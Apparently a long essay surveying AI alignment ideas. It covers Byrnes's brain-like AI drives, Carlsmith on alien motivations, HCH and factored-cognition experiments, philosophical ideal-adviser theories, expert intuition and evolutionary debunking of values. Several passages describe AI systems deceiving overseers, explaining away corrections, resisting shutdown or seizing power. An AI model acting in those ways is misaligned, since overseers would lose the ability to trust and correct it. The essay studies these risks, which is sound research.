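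To build such a drive, programmers would first have to find or create concepts of human emotions inside the AI, then make sure it used them when it thought about people. Byrnes would like a detailed model of human emotions for the first task, but nobody has one. Software that detects faces and speech could help with the second. Even an exact copy of the human drives might not work, because an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body and culture, or at human speed.

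In a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, Byrnes has the optimist argue that extremely strong sympathy would lead to the heroin and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overriding everything else. This would follow if the effect grew gradually with the strength of the sympathy, but it might change abruptly. An AI that always picks the option with the highest total could ignore sympathy up to some threshold and act on sympathy alone above it. The pessimist grants that the argument has some force, but points out that nobody knows the right strength.

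As a reply to the psychopath objection, this work mostly concedes the point. The learning method makes the AI capable, and the programmers choose drives to determine what it aims for, which looks a lot like the usual kind of plan. The drives still act through the AI's own understanding of people, as the thesis holds, so they could become more discerning as that understanding improves, but this is all that remains of the thesis. Byrnes isn't confident about any of this. The plan is for an emergency in which somebody has already built a ruthless brain-like AI, and Byrnes expects human extinction in that scenario even so.

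### Whether goals survive learning

Even if a system started out with good goals, its learning could change them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes treats open-ended learning as a source of severe problems separate from goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the intended one, as with the program that paid any invoice under £1,000.

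In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences and industries, as humanity did, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argued that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound. They would therefore have to keep what helped them achieve their goals, and this would gradually dilute what they had learned from human text. If each century of learning replaced half of what guided their behaviour, less than a thousandth of the original would remain after ten centuries.

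A commenter answered that people in the same box would also keep ideas that worked, but their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. This seems fair, and it suggests an advantage of Byrnes's two-part design, in which learning doesn't rewrite the steering subsystem. But stable drives don't guarantee stable goals. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, yet many want things those ancestors could not have imagined. *Notes on technical alignment* lists a "value drift dilemma" among the problems Byrnes is still struggling with.

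The other accounts have the same gap. Turner's story covers the child's first day with values his mother has somehow implanted. The participant complains that nobody has explained how simple values combine into complex ones without losing the original goals. Demski hopes that a system that starts with good interpretations of feedback will use them to reach better ones, but a system that starts with bad interpretations could use the same freedom to explain away its overseers' corrections. People would also need tools for seeing inside the system to correct its reasoning, and the system might have to run a dangerous hypothesis to evaluate it.

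### Whether safe motivations must be human-like

Even if human-like thinking isn't enough for alignment, it might still be necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives. In their view, such an AI would most want things that are worthless to people, and a superintelligent one would take over the world to get them.

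The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay written shortly before Carlsmith joined Anthropic. The essay calls a motivation "human-like" if human concepts structure it. A machine that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count as human-like, so this is another definition that a psychopath would meet. Carlsmith thinks AIs may well be alien even by this undemanding definition, although they learn human concepts such as honesty early in training.

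Carlsmith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that shapes the whole future according to its own values would need to have almost exactly the right values.
2. Developers don't need to build such an AI. They need AIs that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.
3. Refusing an option means recognising it as one of the forbidden kind, which is a task of classification.
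4. A classifier can be reliable enough on new cases even if it doesn't use human concepts.
5. So an AI with somewhat alien motivations can be safe.

The evidence for the fourth step comes from image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make them give answers that no human would give, so they don't see as people do, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might similarly care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and others may reasonably trust both of them.

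How the AI uses the concept also matters. Picking out photographs of cats tolerates more error in the concept than creating the most cat-like image possible, because the second task relies on the concept in extreme cases. Carlsmith hopes that honesty will act as a filter. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without trying to be as honest as possible.

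The comparison is weakest where an AI searches for its own options. Photographers don't choose cats that will confuse a classifier, but an AI told to make as much money as possible will look for profitable plans, and some of the most profitable may be plans that its filter ought to reject. If the filter misses a few of these, the AI is most likely to choose them. Carlsmith recognises this as a central difficulty, and accepts in a footnote that small errors are a serious problem when a concept has to restrain some other pursuit.

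Carlsmith answers that the AI would be making money only because it was instructed to. If it failed to understand its instructions, it might also stop trying to make money, and so become useless instead of dangerous. This could happen, but the AI might misunderstand only part of its instructions. If it were told to make money without breaking the law, it could still try to make money but misunderstand the legal restriction.

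The stakes also differ, since someone who sorts a million photographs can tolerate a hundred mistakes, but one successful seizure of power by an AI would be too many. Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be far higher for AIs that might destroy the world, and would also limit the dangerous options open to them. The argument therefore works best for AIs of intermediate ability, and Carlsmith mainly wants to apply it to those. Carlsmith calls relying on alien motives in AIs smarter than people "extremely dangerous" and says researchers should use the earlier systems to find an alternative.

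I think Carlsmith shows that a motivation can be alien without being catastrophic. We don't know how alien it can safely be, and Carlsmith notes that nobody has made a detailed argument that small errors in an AI's willingness to accept correction would lead to disaster.

Even Carlsmith sees one clear advantage in human-like motivations, since people could better predict how an AI would act in a new situation. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend human-like reasoning on similar grounds. They want AI systems used for high-stakes decisions to reason as their users do and to report that reasoning faithfully, because this makes the systems easier to understand and trust. Many of the users they surveyed called such reasoning "essential" when the reasons for a decision mattered to them. But an AI that reasons as its user does will tend to overlook whatever the user overlooks,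 so the user may follow every step of its argument and still approve a mistake.

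## Idealised human judgement

A user can follow every step of an argument and still approve a mistake that they might have noticed with another hour or a second opinion. Many writers on alignment therefore replace a person's actual judgement with an idealised one, which is what the person would conclude with more time, information and help, and with fewer errors.

Suppose a nurse accepts a job abroad without knowing that the hospital is about to close his new ward. His friends can call the decision a mistake without claiming to know better than he does how he should live, because he would have refused the job if he had known. An expert who advised him not to move, by contrast, might just have different tastes. Idealised judgement therefore offers a standard that can correct people's approval but is still their own. The definition of reward hacking already relies on such a standard.

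The drawback is that nobody can observe an idealised verdict. The verdict depends on which better conditions we have in mind, and we have to describe those conditions without circularly defining them as "whatever conditions would lead Hugh to the right answer".

### A person who consults copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) describes the conditions with a thought experiment he first posted in 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The abbreviation HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", is recursive like the process it names.

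It is easiest to build this up from the bottom. Let H(q, M) be the answer that Hugh gives to question q, in a fixed amount of time, when he can consult machine M. Then

A₀(q) = H(q, nothing)

A₁(q) = H(q, A₀)

Aₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Aₙ)

A₀ is Hugh on his own. A₁ is Hugh with helpers who have no helpers, and each further step adds a level. HCH has no last level. It is a machine A for which

A(q) = H(q, A) for every question q.

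The research organisation Ought describes a finite version of HCH in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes, and the whole tree shares a limited number of calls. As that limit rises, this version approaches HCH.

Christiano wrote that HCH was, for the time being, his best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. The definition is precise because it refers only to what Hugh would do and needs no theory of wisdom or truth. Christiano also hoped that systems built to approximate HCH would be aligned with enlightened judgement, provided the human was "suitably prudent and wise", but the definition doesn't give the human those qualities.

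The equation also doesn't always determine the answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, it becomes A(q) = A(q), which any answer satisfies. A commenter on Christiano's post described a worse case that also satisfies the equation. The machine answers every question with the same message, and that message brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the equation has a whole class of solutions when chains of questions never end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Another commenter suggested that Hugh answer any question he can and split the others into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he would name a few simpler results that would prove it, and his copies would do the same with each of those until someone reached a result they could prove directly.

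### Weak and strong HCH

Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. In weak HCH, questions travel down the tree and answers travel up, and a copy's work ends when it answers. In strong HCH, the copies can also communicate directly and share a memory that all of them can read and write. Christiano endorsed Zhu's account as reasonable. Zhu warns that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

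Suppose a copy tells Hugh that he could afford to live near the new hospital, and Hugh wonders whether it remembered childcare. In strong HCH he can ask the copy that did the calculation, but in weak HCH he has to ask a new copy that knows nothing about it. Ought also describes pointers, labels that stand for data nobody has opened yet. They let Hugh hand over a list of a million entries for sorting, which he would not have time to read himself.

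A tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, with each copy performing one small step. This makes the tree more powerful, but less obviously a source of Hugh's judgement. Zhu compares the people in such a system to ants in a colony. A copy who changes one symbol according to a rule sheet uses very little judgement, and the answer may depend much more on the rules than on the person applying them.

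### What a large tree can do

In an example of the scheme, each person has one hour and can ask ten sub-questions, and the tree extends five levels below Hugh. Time spent waiting for answers does not count towards the hour.

| Level | People | Total hours so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 111 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 11,111 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 111,111 |

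The tree holds 111,111 person-hours, or about 56 working years of 2,000 hours, but it is not much like Hugh working for 56 years. After ten years of studying law, Hugh would notice things in a contract that he could not have noticed before, whereas nobody in the tree studies anything for more than an hour. Nine tenths of the people are on the bottom level with no one to consult, so they can only answer questions that Hugh could answer in an hour with what he already knows. At the top, Hugh has at most six minutes for each of his ten answers, and anything the other 111,110 people discover can reach him only through those answers.

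Hugh could still learn much of what he needs to know about the job, because copies can look into rents, visas and the hospital's finances separately and report in a few sentences. If they find out about the ward, one sentence is enough to change his mind. But other questions might be harder to divide this way, and then most of the 56 years would be wasted.

A commenter asked Christiano what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had a day and ten queries, or about 1.1 billion person-days in total. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, this would be roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", but said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

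The general argument for optimism is that difficult insights are chains of easier ones. Zhu illustrates it with Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Zhu assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time needed by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

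The arithmetic is right, but a sceptic would deny the assumption that time can always make up for talent. Christiano himself thinks the assumption fails for chimpanzees and holds for most people above some threshold. The example also concerns one person who remembers what they learned a billion years ago. Zhu concedes that weak HCH would struggle to design a rocket if its human had never learned calculus. The shared memory of strong HCH might solve this, but Zhu was still unsure how it would work in detail.

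### Experiments on splitting questions

The factored cognition hypothesis is the optimistic assumption that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly breaking them into parts that somebody can solve without knowing about the whole. This is a stronger assumption than ordinary division of labour requires, where, for example, an engineer who designs the steering for a car knows that it is for a car.

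Goldhaber and Evans report an early test from 2018 in *solving math problems by relay*. They recruited 103 programmers to work on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem started, which is within the range for one person working alone.

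In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived to the 41st player, because it was hard to understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and made the most progress when a predecessor had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans warn against reading much into the result, since the players were inexperienced and there was no rigorous comparison with solo work. The relay also differed from HCH, which is a tree rather than a chain.

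Ought (2020) came closer to HCH by testing whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Other participants each judged a single step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

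Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This looks promising for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving falsehoods. But Ought chose the threshold for accepting a claim and the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Under another reasonable setting, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true, because judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

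Many of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it described "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would have seen that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The second expert could not find a short quotation that made this clear, because the evidence was spread across the review.

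Engineers now routinely split tasks among AI agents, which provides much more evidence. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on four sets of long tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent completed 77 per cent of a set of command-line tasks, while three existing methods of splitting the work completed 67 to 71 per cent. On a set of everyday assignments, the single agent scored 54 and the same three methods scored 53 to 66. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how tightly the steps depend on one another. Splitting tends to help when two parts of a task are independent except for a single link, and to hurt when later steps draw on many earlier ones.

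Their teams had only one level of helpers, and letting helpers create further helpers did not reliably improve the results. This is discouraging for a scheme that relies on many levels of helpers, although a single agent could often do these tasks alone. Splitting up the work can severely reduce performance when each step depends on the last. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a planning test on which every way of splitting the work lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent.

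In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) try to explain why some studies find that splitting work among agents helps and others do not. They discuss a theorem that no team can outperform a single decision-maker with the same information unless its members bring in something new. But the theorem assumes that the single decision-maker has unlimited capacity, while real agents make more errors as they have more material to process. Handing work to fresh agents avoids this but loses some information each time.

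In Anchan and Sen's illustrative figures, a lone agent's risk of failing a step grows from about 1 per cent at the start to 19 per cent at the hundredth step. A fresh agent's risk stays near 1 per cent, but each handover adds a risk of about 2 per cent. If one failure ruins the task, these figures imply that a team using a new agent for every step becomes more likely to succeed than a lone agent at 22 steps. At 100 steps, the team succeeds about 5 per cent of the time and the lone agent about twice in 100,000 attempts.

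Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss for a real model on a bookkeeping task. They predicted that splitting the work would start to help at a depth of 10 steps, and it did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, though they tested nothing shorter than 20. They also cite a system that made no errors in a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle by giving each agent one move and taking votes. An agent in that puzzle needs only the current position and the rules to choose the next move, whereas a decision about whether to emigrate offers no similarly compact set of information to give an agent.

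Isolation can also help an overseer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a language model answered each sub-question without seeing the others or the original question. The researchers expected this to reduce biased reasoning. The paper reports that the model's stated reasoning became a more faithful account of how it reached its answer. Similarly, a copy of Hugh who is asked only about rents can't skew the figures to support a move he secretly wants to make.

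All this evidence concerns small trees, and defenders of HCH can fairly answer that larger ones might succeed where small ones fail. Ought expected deeper arguments to capture more of the context that its judges missed. But adding copies of Hugh doesn't remove the errors they all share. If three copies are each wrong one time in ten, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help when they are wrong because Hugh has never heard of a certain tax, since all three then make the same mistake. A large tree may also favour persuasive errors. If copies pass up whichever answers they find most convincing, a false answer can reach the top by convincing Hugh at every level.

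Ought suggests one remedy, which is to let copies inspect a record of the whole tree. It admits that reasoning about such a large record is difficult when no one can see more than a small part of it, probably for the same reasons as the original problem, so a tree that could reason well about the record might not need the remedy.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Long before HCH, philosophers were defining good judgement through imaginary, improved judges. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experience at once. The observer is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Firth did not include moral knowledge because the theory was meant to explain what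 moral knowledge is about.

This observer has no particular connection with Hugh. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt (1979) asked instead which of a person's own desires would survive if that person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. If Hugh wants to work abroad only because he imagines that nurses there have short shifts, the desire should fade once he has thoroughly absorbed the real rota. Brandt meant the process to be value-free, so nobody may use praise, prestige or moral language to influence Hugh.

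In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines an adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account this makes clear fluids good for Lonnie.

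The adviser's wishes *for* the ordinary person are what matter. A fully informed Hugh would not need a guidebook to his new city, but he would want the ordinary Hugh to buy one.

David Lewis and Michael Smith extended the approach to value and reasons in general. Their dispositional accounts define value by how people are disposed to respond in suitable conditions, somewhat as one might define "poisonous" by what a substance would do to someone who ate it. Lewis argues in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when imaginatively acquainted with it as fully as possible. On this account, to value something is to want to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would stop doesn't value smoking.

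*The Moral Problem* (Smith, 1994) argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Being fully rational requires true beliefs and a coherent set of desires, which people reach by adjusting principles and particular wishes to fit each other (a method related to reflective equilibrium). Smith also argued that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for a given situation. Lewis did not require this agreement and accepted that the answer might vary between populations.

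HCH has the same form as a dispositional account, because it defines the right answer as what Hugh would say in certain conditions, but it changes him much less. Lonnie-Plus knows everything relevant, while each copy of Hugh knows only what he knows now and what he can learn in an hour. This makes HCH easier to imitate, and training methods that strengthen an overseer with AI assistants are meant to approximate it. However, a defender of HCH has to show that the tree would find the relevant facts, whereas Railton can stipulate that the adviser is fully informed.

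### Whether the philosophers' objections apply to HCH

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman objected that there is no single ideally vivid way to represent a fact. Hugh could learn about night shifts from a table of sleep statistics, a photograph of an exhausted nurse or a novel. All three might be accurate yet leave him with different desires. Brandt's definition therefore needs a rule for choosing between representations, and the facts don't provide one.

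HCH faces the same problem whenever one copy writes an answer for another. The copy might write that one nurse in ten leaves within a year or that nine in ten stay, and Hugh might react differently to the two wordings. A defender can have some copies reword the answers and others check whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion stays the same, Velleman's objection is much weaker for that question. If it changes, HCH still produces an answer, but that answer depends on which wording Hugh is disposed to pick. A different choice would have been equally well informed, so it is hard to see why this one should count as enlightened.

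David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asked how an adviser could come to know all the lives that a person might lead. Reports would not be enough if part of the value of a life lies in what it is like to live it. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how the adviser experienced the later ones. Someone who has known city life can't experience an Amish upbringing the way a person who had known nothing else would. Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and finally remembers them all, but doubted that this adviser would be well placed to compare them.

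Connie Rosati reached a related conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How people experience a life depends on their character and history. The traits that let someone appreciate a life of quiet devotion may prevent them from appreciating a life of risk and ambition, so there may be no single point of view from which anyone could grasp both.

HCH seems well placed to answer this, because no single copy has to grasp everything. One copy can consider life abroad while another considers life at home, and neither affects the other. HCH is like Sobel's forgetful adviser without the final moment of remembering. But someone still has to compare the two lives, using only the copies' reports. Ought's judges faced a milder version of this problem. In one review, Ebert's long paragraph on the small humiliations of a woman's daily life made the film sound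 good, though no single sentence was much evidence of its quality. If short quotations can't convey the effect of such a paragraph to a judge, a page of notes from a copy is unlikely to convey what a whole life is like.

A defender might add more rounds of comparison, in which copies compare lives two at a time and pass the winners on to the next round. This keeps every step small, but the copies are still comparing reports. They may also prefer the first life to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, in which case the winner depends on the order of the rounds. The objection therefore still largely applies to questions about how to live. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a company's accounts hide a fraud, because a report can contain everything that matters.

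Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser would have any authority over the original person. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life might have a character so unlike Hugh's that Hugh would have no reason to care what it wanted for him. Sobel suggested that the adviser might regard ordinary life as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the original person would be better off dead.

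HCH does better here than the philosophers' theories because its verdict comes from an ordinary Hugh who has spent an hour with ten reports, not from a superhuman version of him who might despise his life. This advantage depends on Hugh being able to understand the reports. If the tree does something far beyond him, as a strong HCH running a large program might, he has to take its conclusions on trust, and the question of authority arises again.

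Rosati's last objection is that nobody can choose the ideal adviser's capacities and traits without making judgements about what makes someone a good judge. For example, requiring the adviser to be calm is clearly right if strong feelings distort judgement, but a mistake if grief or anger can reveal what matters.

HCH also involves many choices, though they are less conspicuous. Someone has to choose which person to copy, on which day, how long each turn lasts and which sources he may consult. Hugh may be more cautious in the week after a friend's funeral than in the week before. With a day per turn, he might change his mind about something that seemed clear after an hour, but he might also talk himself into a foolish plan. Christiano's condition that the person be prudent and wise is an explicit value judgement, and HCH can't settle it without circularity, because asking Hugh's tree whether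 Hugh is wise enough would mean relying on the wisdom in question.

Defenders can reply that they never needed a neutral definition of the good. Zhu says that Christiano's programme aims to build an assistant that reasons in ways people consider safe and helpful, whether or not it reaches the conclusions they would have. It does not aim to specify human values. The conditions for judgement therefore only have to be good enough to catch serious mistakes, and people who disagree about how to live can often agree that a sober person with a day to think judges better than a drunk one with a minute. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. The tree becomes a tool for checking an AI's work, and its verdict is Hugh's enlightened judgement only to the extent that he was already a good judge.

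## What would make human judgement good

Calling Hugh a good judge doesn't explain what makes a judgement good. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. We can likewise ask whether people approve of something because it is good, or whether it is good because people would approve of it under suitable conditions.

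Suppose an AI system advises a county to close a village clinic and spend the money on ambulances, and an overseer approves the plan. If the plan's merits don't depend on what anyone thinks, the overseer has to recognise them and may fail. If a plan is good partly because people who are well placed to judge it approve, she mainly has to be one of those people. Plato raised a version of this question, and some philosophers leave it open. They trust a judgement because it fits the judge's other beliefs, or because the right person reached it by a fair procedure.

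### Judgement that tracks the facts

On the simplest account of good judgement, a judge is good if her verdicts follow facts that don't depend on them, as a thermometer's readings follow the temperature. This account can explain how people become better judges, and psychologists know a fair amount about when that happens.

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein studied impressive ones, such as those of fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but in their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The expert's environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

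Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, the political experts whose long-term forecasts Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical events are too complex for anyone to forecast.

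People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His hunches came true because he infected patients by not washing his hands.

Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after the statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Skill at one task also may not carry over to a similar one. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

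Kahneman and Klein were not writing about AI oversight, but it is easy to apply their conditions to what overseers have to judge:

| What the overseer judges | Are there valid cues? | What feedback follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a short program works | yes | clear, within minutes |
| Whether a summary matches an article | yes | clear, if someone rereads the article |
| Whether a line of research will pay off | weak ones | slow and ambiguous |
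| Whether a system is deceiving its overseers | uncertain | often misleading |
| Whether a system would seize power if it could | uncertain | perhaps none until it is too late |
| Whether closing the clinic is fair to the villagers | disputed | none that all sides would accept |

Deception resembles the typhoid case. An overseer who trusts a deceptive system and sees nothing go wrong will grow more confident in it, because successful deception hides the problems that would have led her to change her mind.

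Where cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate in 63 and experts in 8, with no difference in the rest. They also describe a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. The experimenter fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, then gave the clinicians and the formulas new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they did not copy the clinicians' inconsistency. A trusted imitator that is a slightly inexact copy of a person could therefore judge better than that person, though it would still repeat any mistake the person makes consistently.

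The main difficulty for this account is the last row of the table, because no test shows whether it was fair to close the clinic in the way that a blood test eventually shows whether the nurse was right. Anyone who thinks fairness is a fact independent of human attitudes has to explain how people became able to detect it.

### The evolutionary challenge

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce the problem with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill:

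1. Natural selection strongly shaped what people value.
2. It favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not that was truly good.
3. Someone who learns that a belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth loses their justification for it, unless they have independent support.
4. So people's value judgements are unjustified, unless they have independent support.

The conclusion is that people have no right to rely on their values, which is weaker than saying that the values are wrong.

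To support the first step, Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgements found across many cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should repay kindness. She then considers the reverse: creatures that thought they should punish anyone who helped them and harm their own children would have left few descendants, and such values are not widespread among people. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Street claims that people inherit simple tendencies, which culture and reflection then shape, rather than complete moral judgements, and she admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

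Her second step is a dilemma for realists, who hold that some truths about value are independent of all our attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with these truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, and this explanation of why people care for their children doesn't depend on whether they should.

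Some moral realists defend the idea that selection favoured a grasp of moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that all three main objections to this idea fail. Other realists don't rely on it. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's realism needs no such link between evolution and moral truth, but it faces another version of Street's dilemma.

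A common reply is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out one version, in which the argument, if it defeats realism about what we have reason to do, also defeats realism about what we have reason to believe, which is much harder to give up. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* attributes to the philosopher Katia Vavova the related reply that evolutionary debunking leads to scepticism about everything.

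Natural selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs about ordinary facts. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes rats that ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill, in some cases 12 hours later. After one episode, they avoided the flavour. Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with distinctive food. If so, the rats' rule is usually wrong, but it could still help them survive. Suppose one suspicious food in ten is poisonous, and a poisoning does as much harm as missing 100 meals. A rat that avoids all ten foods then loses ten meals, while a rat that eats them all loses the equivalent of 100.

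People can correct errors of this kind by testing the food. Critics of the debunking argument can object that it would also discredit such tests, since every test relies on eyesight and memory, which evolved too. But detecting cliffs clearly helped our ancestors survive, and it's much harder to explain why having true beliefs about fairness would have. The objection therefore weakens the debunking argument but doesn't refute it.

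Debunking is more plausible when it targets only some values. Dale and Saad mention philosophers who use it against the desire for retribution, the preference for our own species, or selfishness as opposed to universal benevolence. People who accept one of these narrower arguments can still use their other values to correct themselves.

Dale and Saad also show that debunking arguments matter for alignment even if they are unsound. A capable AI with internet access will come across them. If developers align it without ever exposing it to such arguments, its values may change when it first encounters one after release. Deleting the arguments from its training data would probably not help, because the AI could reinvent them. It might also notice that they were missing and conclude that they would have justified changing its values. Teaching it to accept a few good ones is risky too. An AI that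 learns to reject prejudice against other species on the grounds that it comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject people's special concern for friends and family.

They advise that AIs should err towards changing their values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one won't make a dangerous AI safe.

Human-like reasoning doesn't supply the correct response to a debunking argument, because the experts an AI would imitate disagree. Human approval doesn't supply it either. Raters can recognise a backflip more easily than they can do one, but they have no such advantage in judging a debunking argument, and Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to let a high-stakes decision depend on how an ordinary adult responds to one. They suggest training AIs to seek an overseer's approval before any high-stakes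 action. This returns the decision to people whose own values are under challenge, so it can't show that those values are right. It's defensible as a precaution, since people can reconsider a refusal later but can't undo a catastrophe.

### Judgement that hangs together

An overseer who has no independent facts to check her values against can still check them against one another. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) explains a method of this kind that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described for rules of reasoning. In this method, people give up a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Goodman held that once the rules and inferences agree, neither needs further justification.

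John Rawls called this agreement *reflective equilibrium* and applied the method to ethics. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. Suppose the overseer is convinced that a county should spend its health budget where it will save the most lives, and equally convinced that it shouldn't leave a village without a doctor. If spending the money on ambulances would save more lives than keeping the village doctor, she has to revise one of these convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which only makes her existing views consistent, from the wide version that Rawls preferred. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

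The best argument for the method is that any criticism of one judgement relies on others. Even a debunking argument fits into it, since someone who learns that an intuition has a disreputable origin can weigh that fact and drop the intuition. Critics complain that a method which absorbs every objection is empty. Scanlon largely accepts the description but points out that the method excludes the idea that any class of judgements is justified before the process begins.

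L. Jonathan Cohen (2008), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, used similar reasoning to defend ordinary people against the psychologists. He found it paradoxical that experimenters accuse their student subjects of serious and systematic errors when students like these go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Stich reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

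1. The only evidence for how people ought to reason comes from their intuitions about particular cases.
2. The correct norms are the simplest set of principles that accounts for most of these intuitions.
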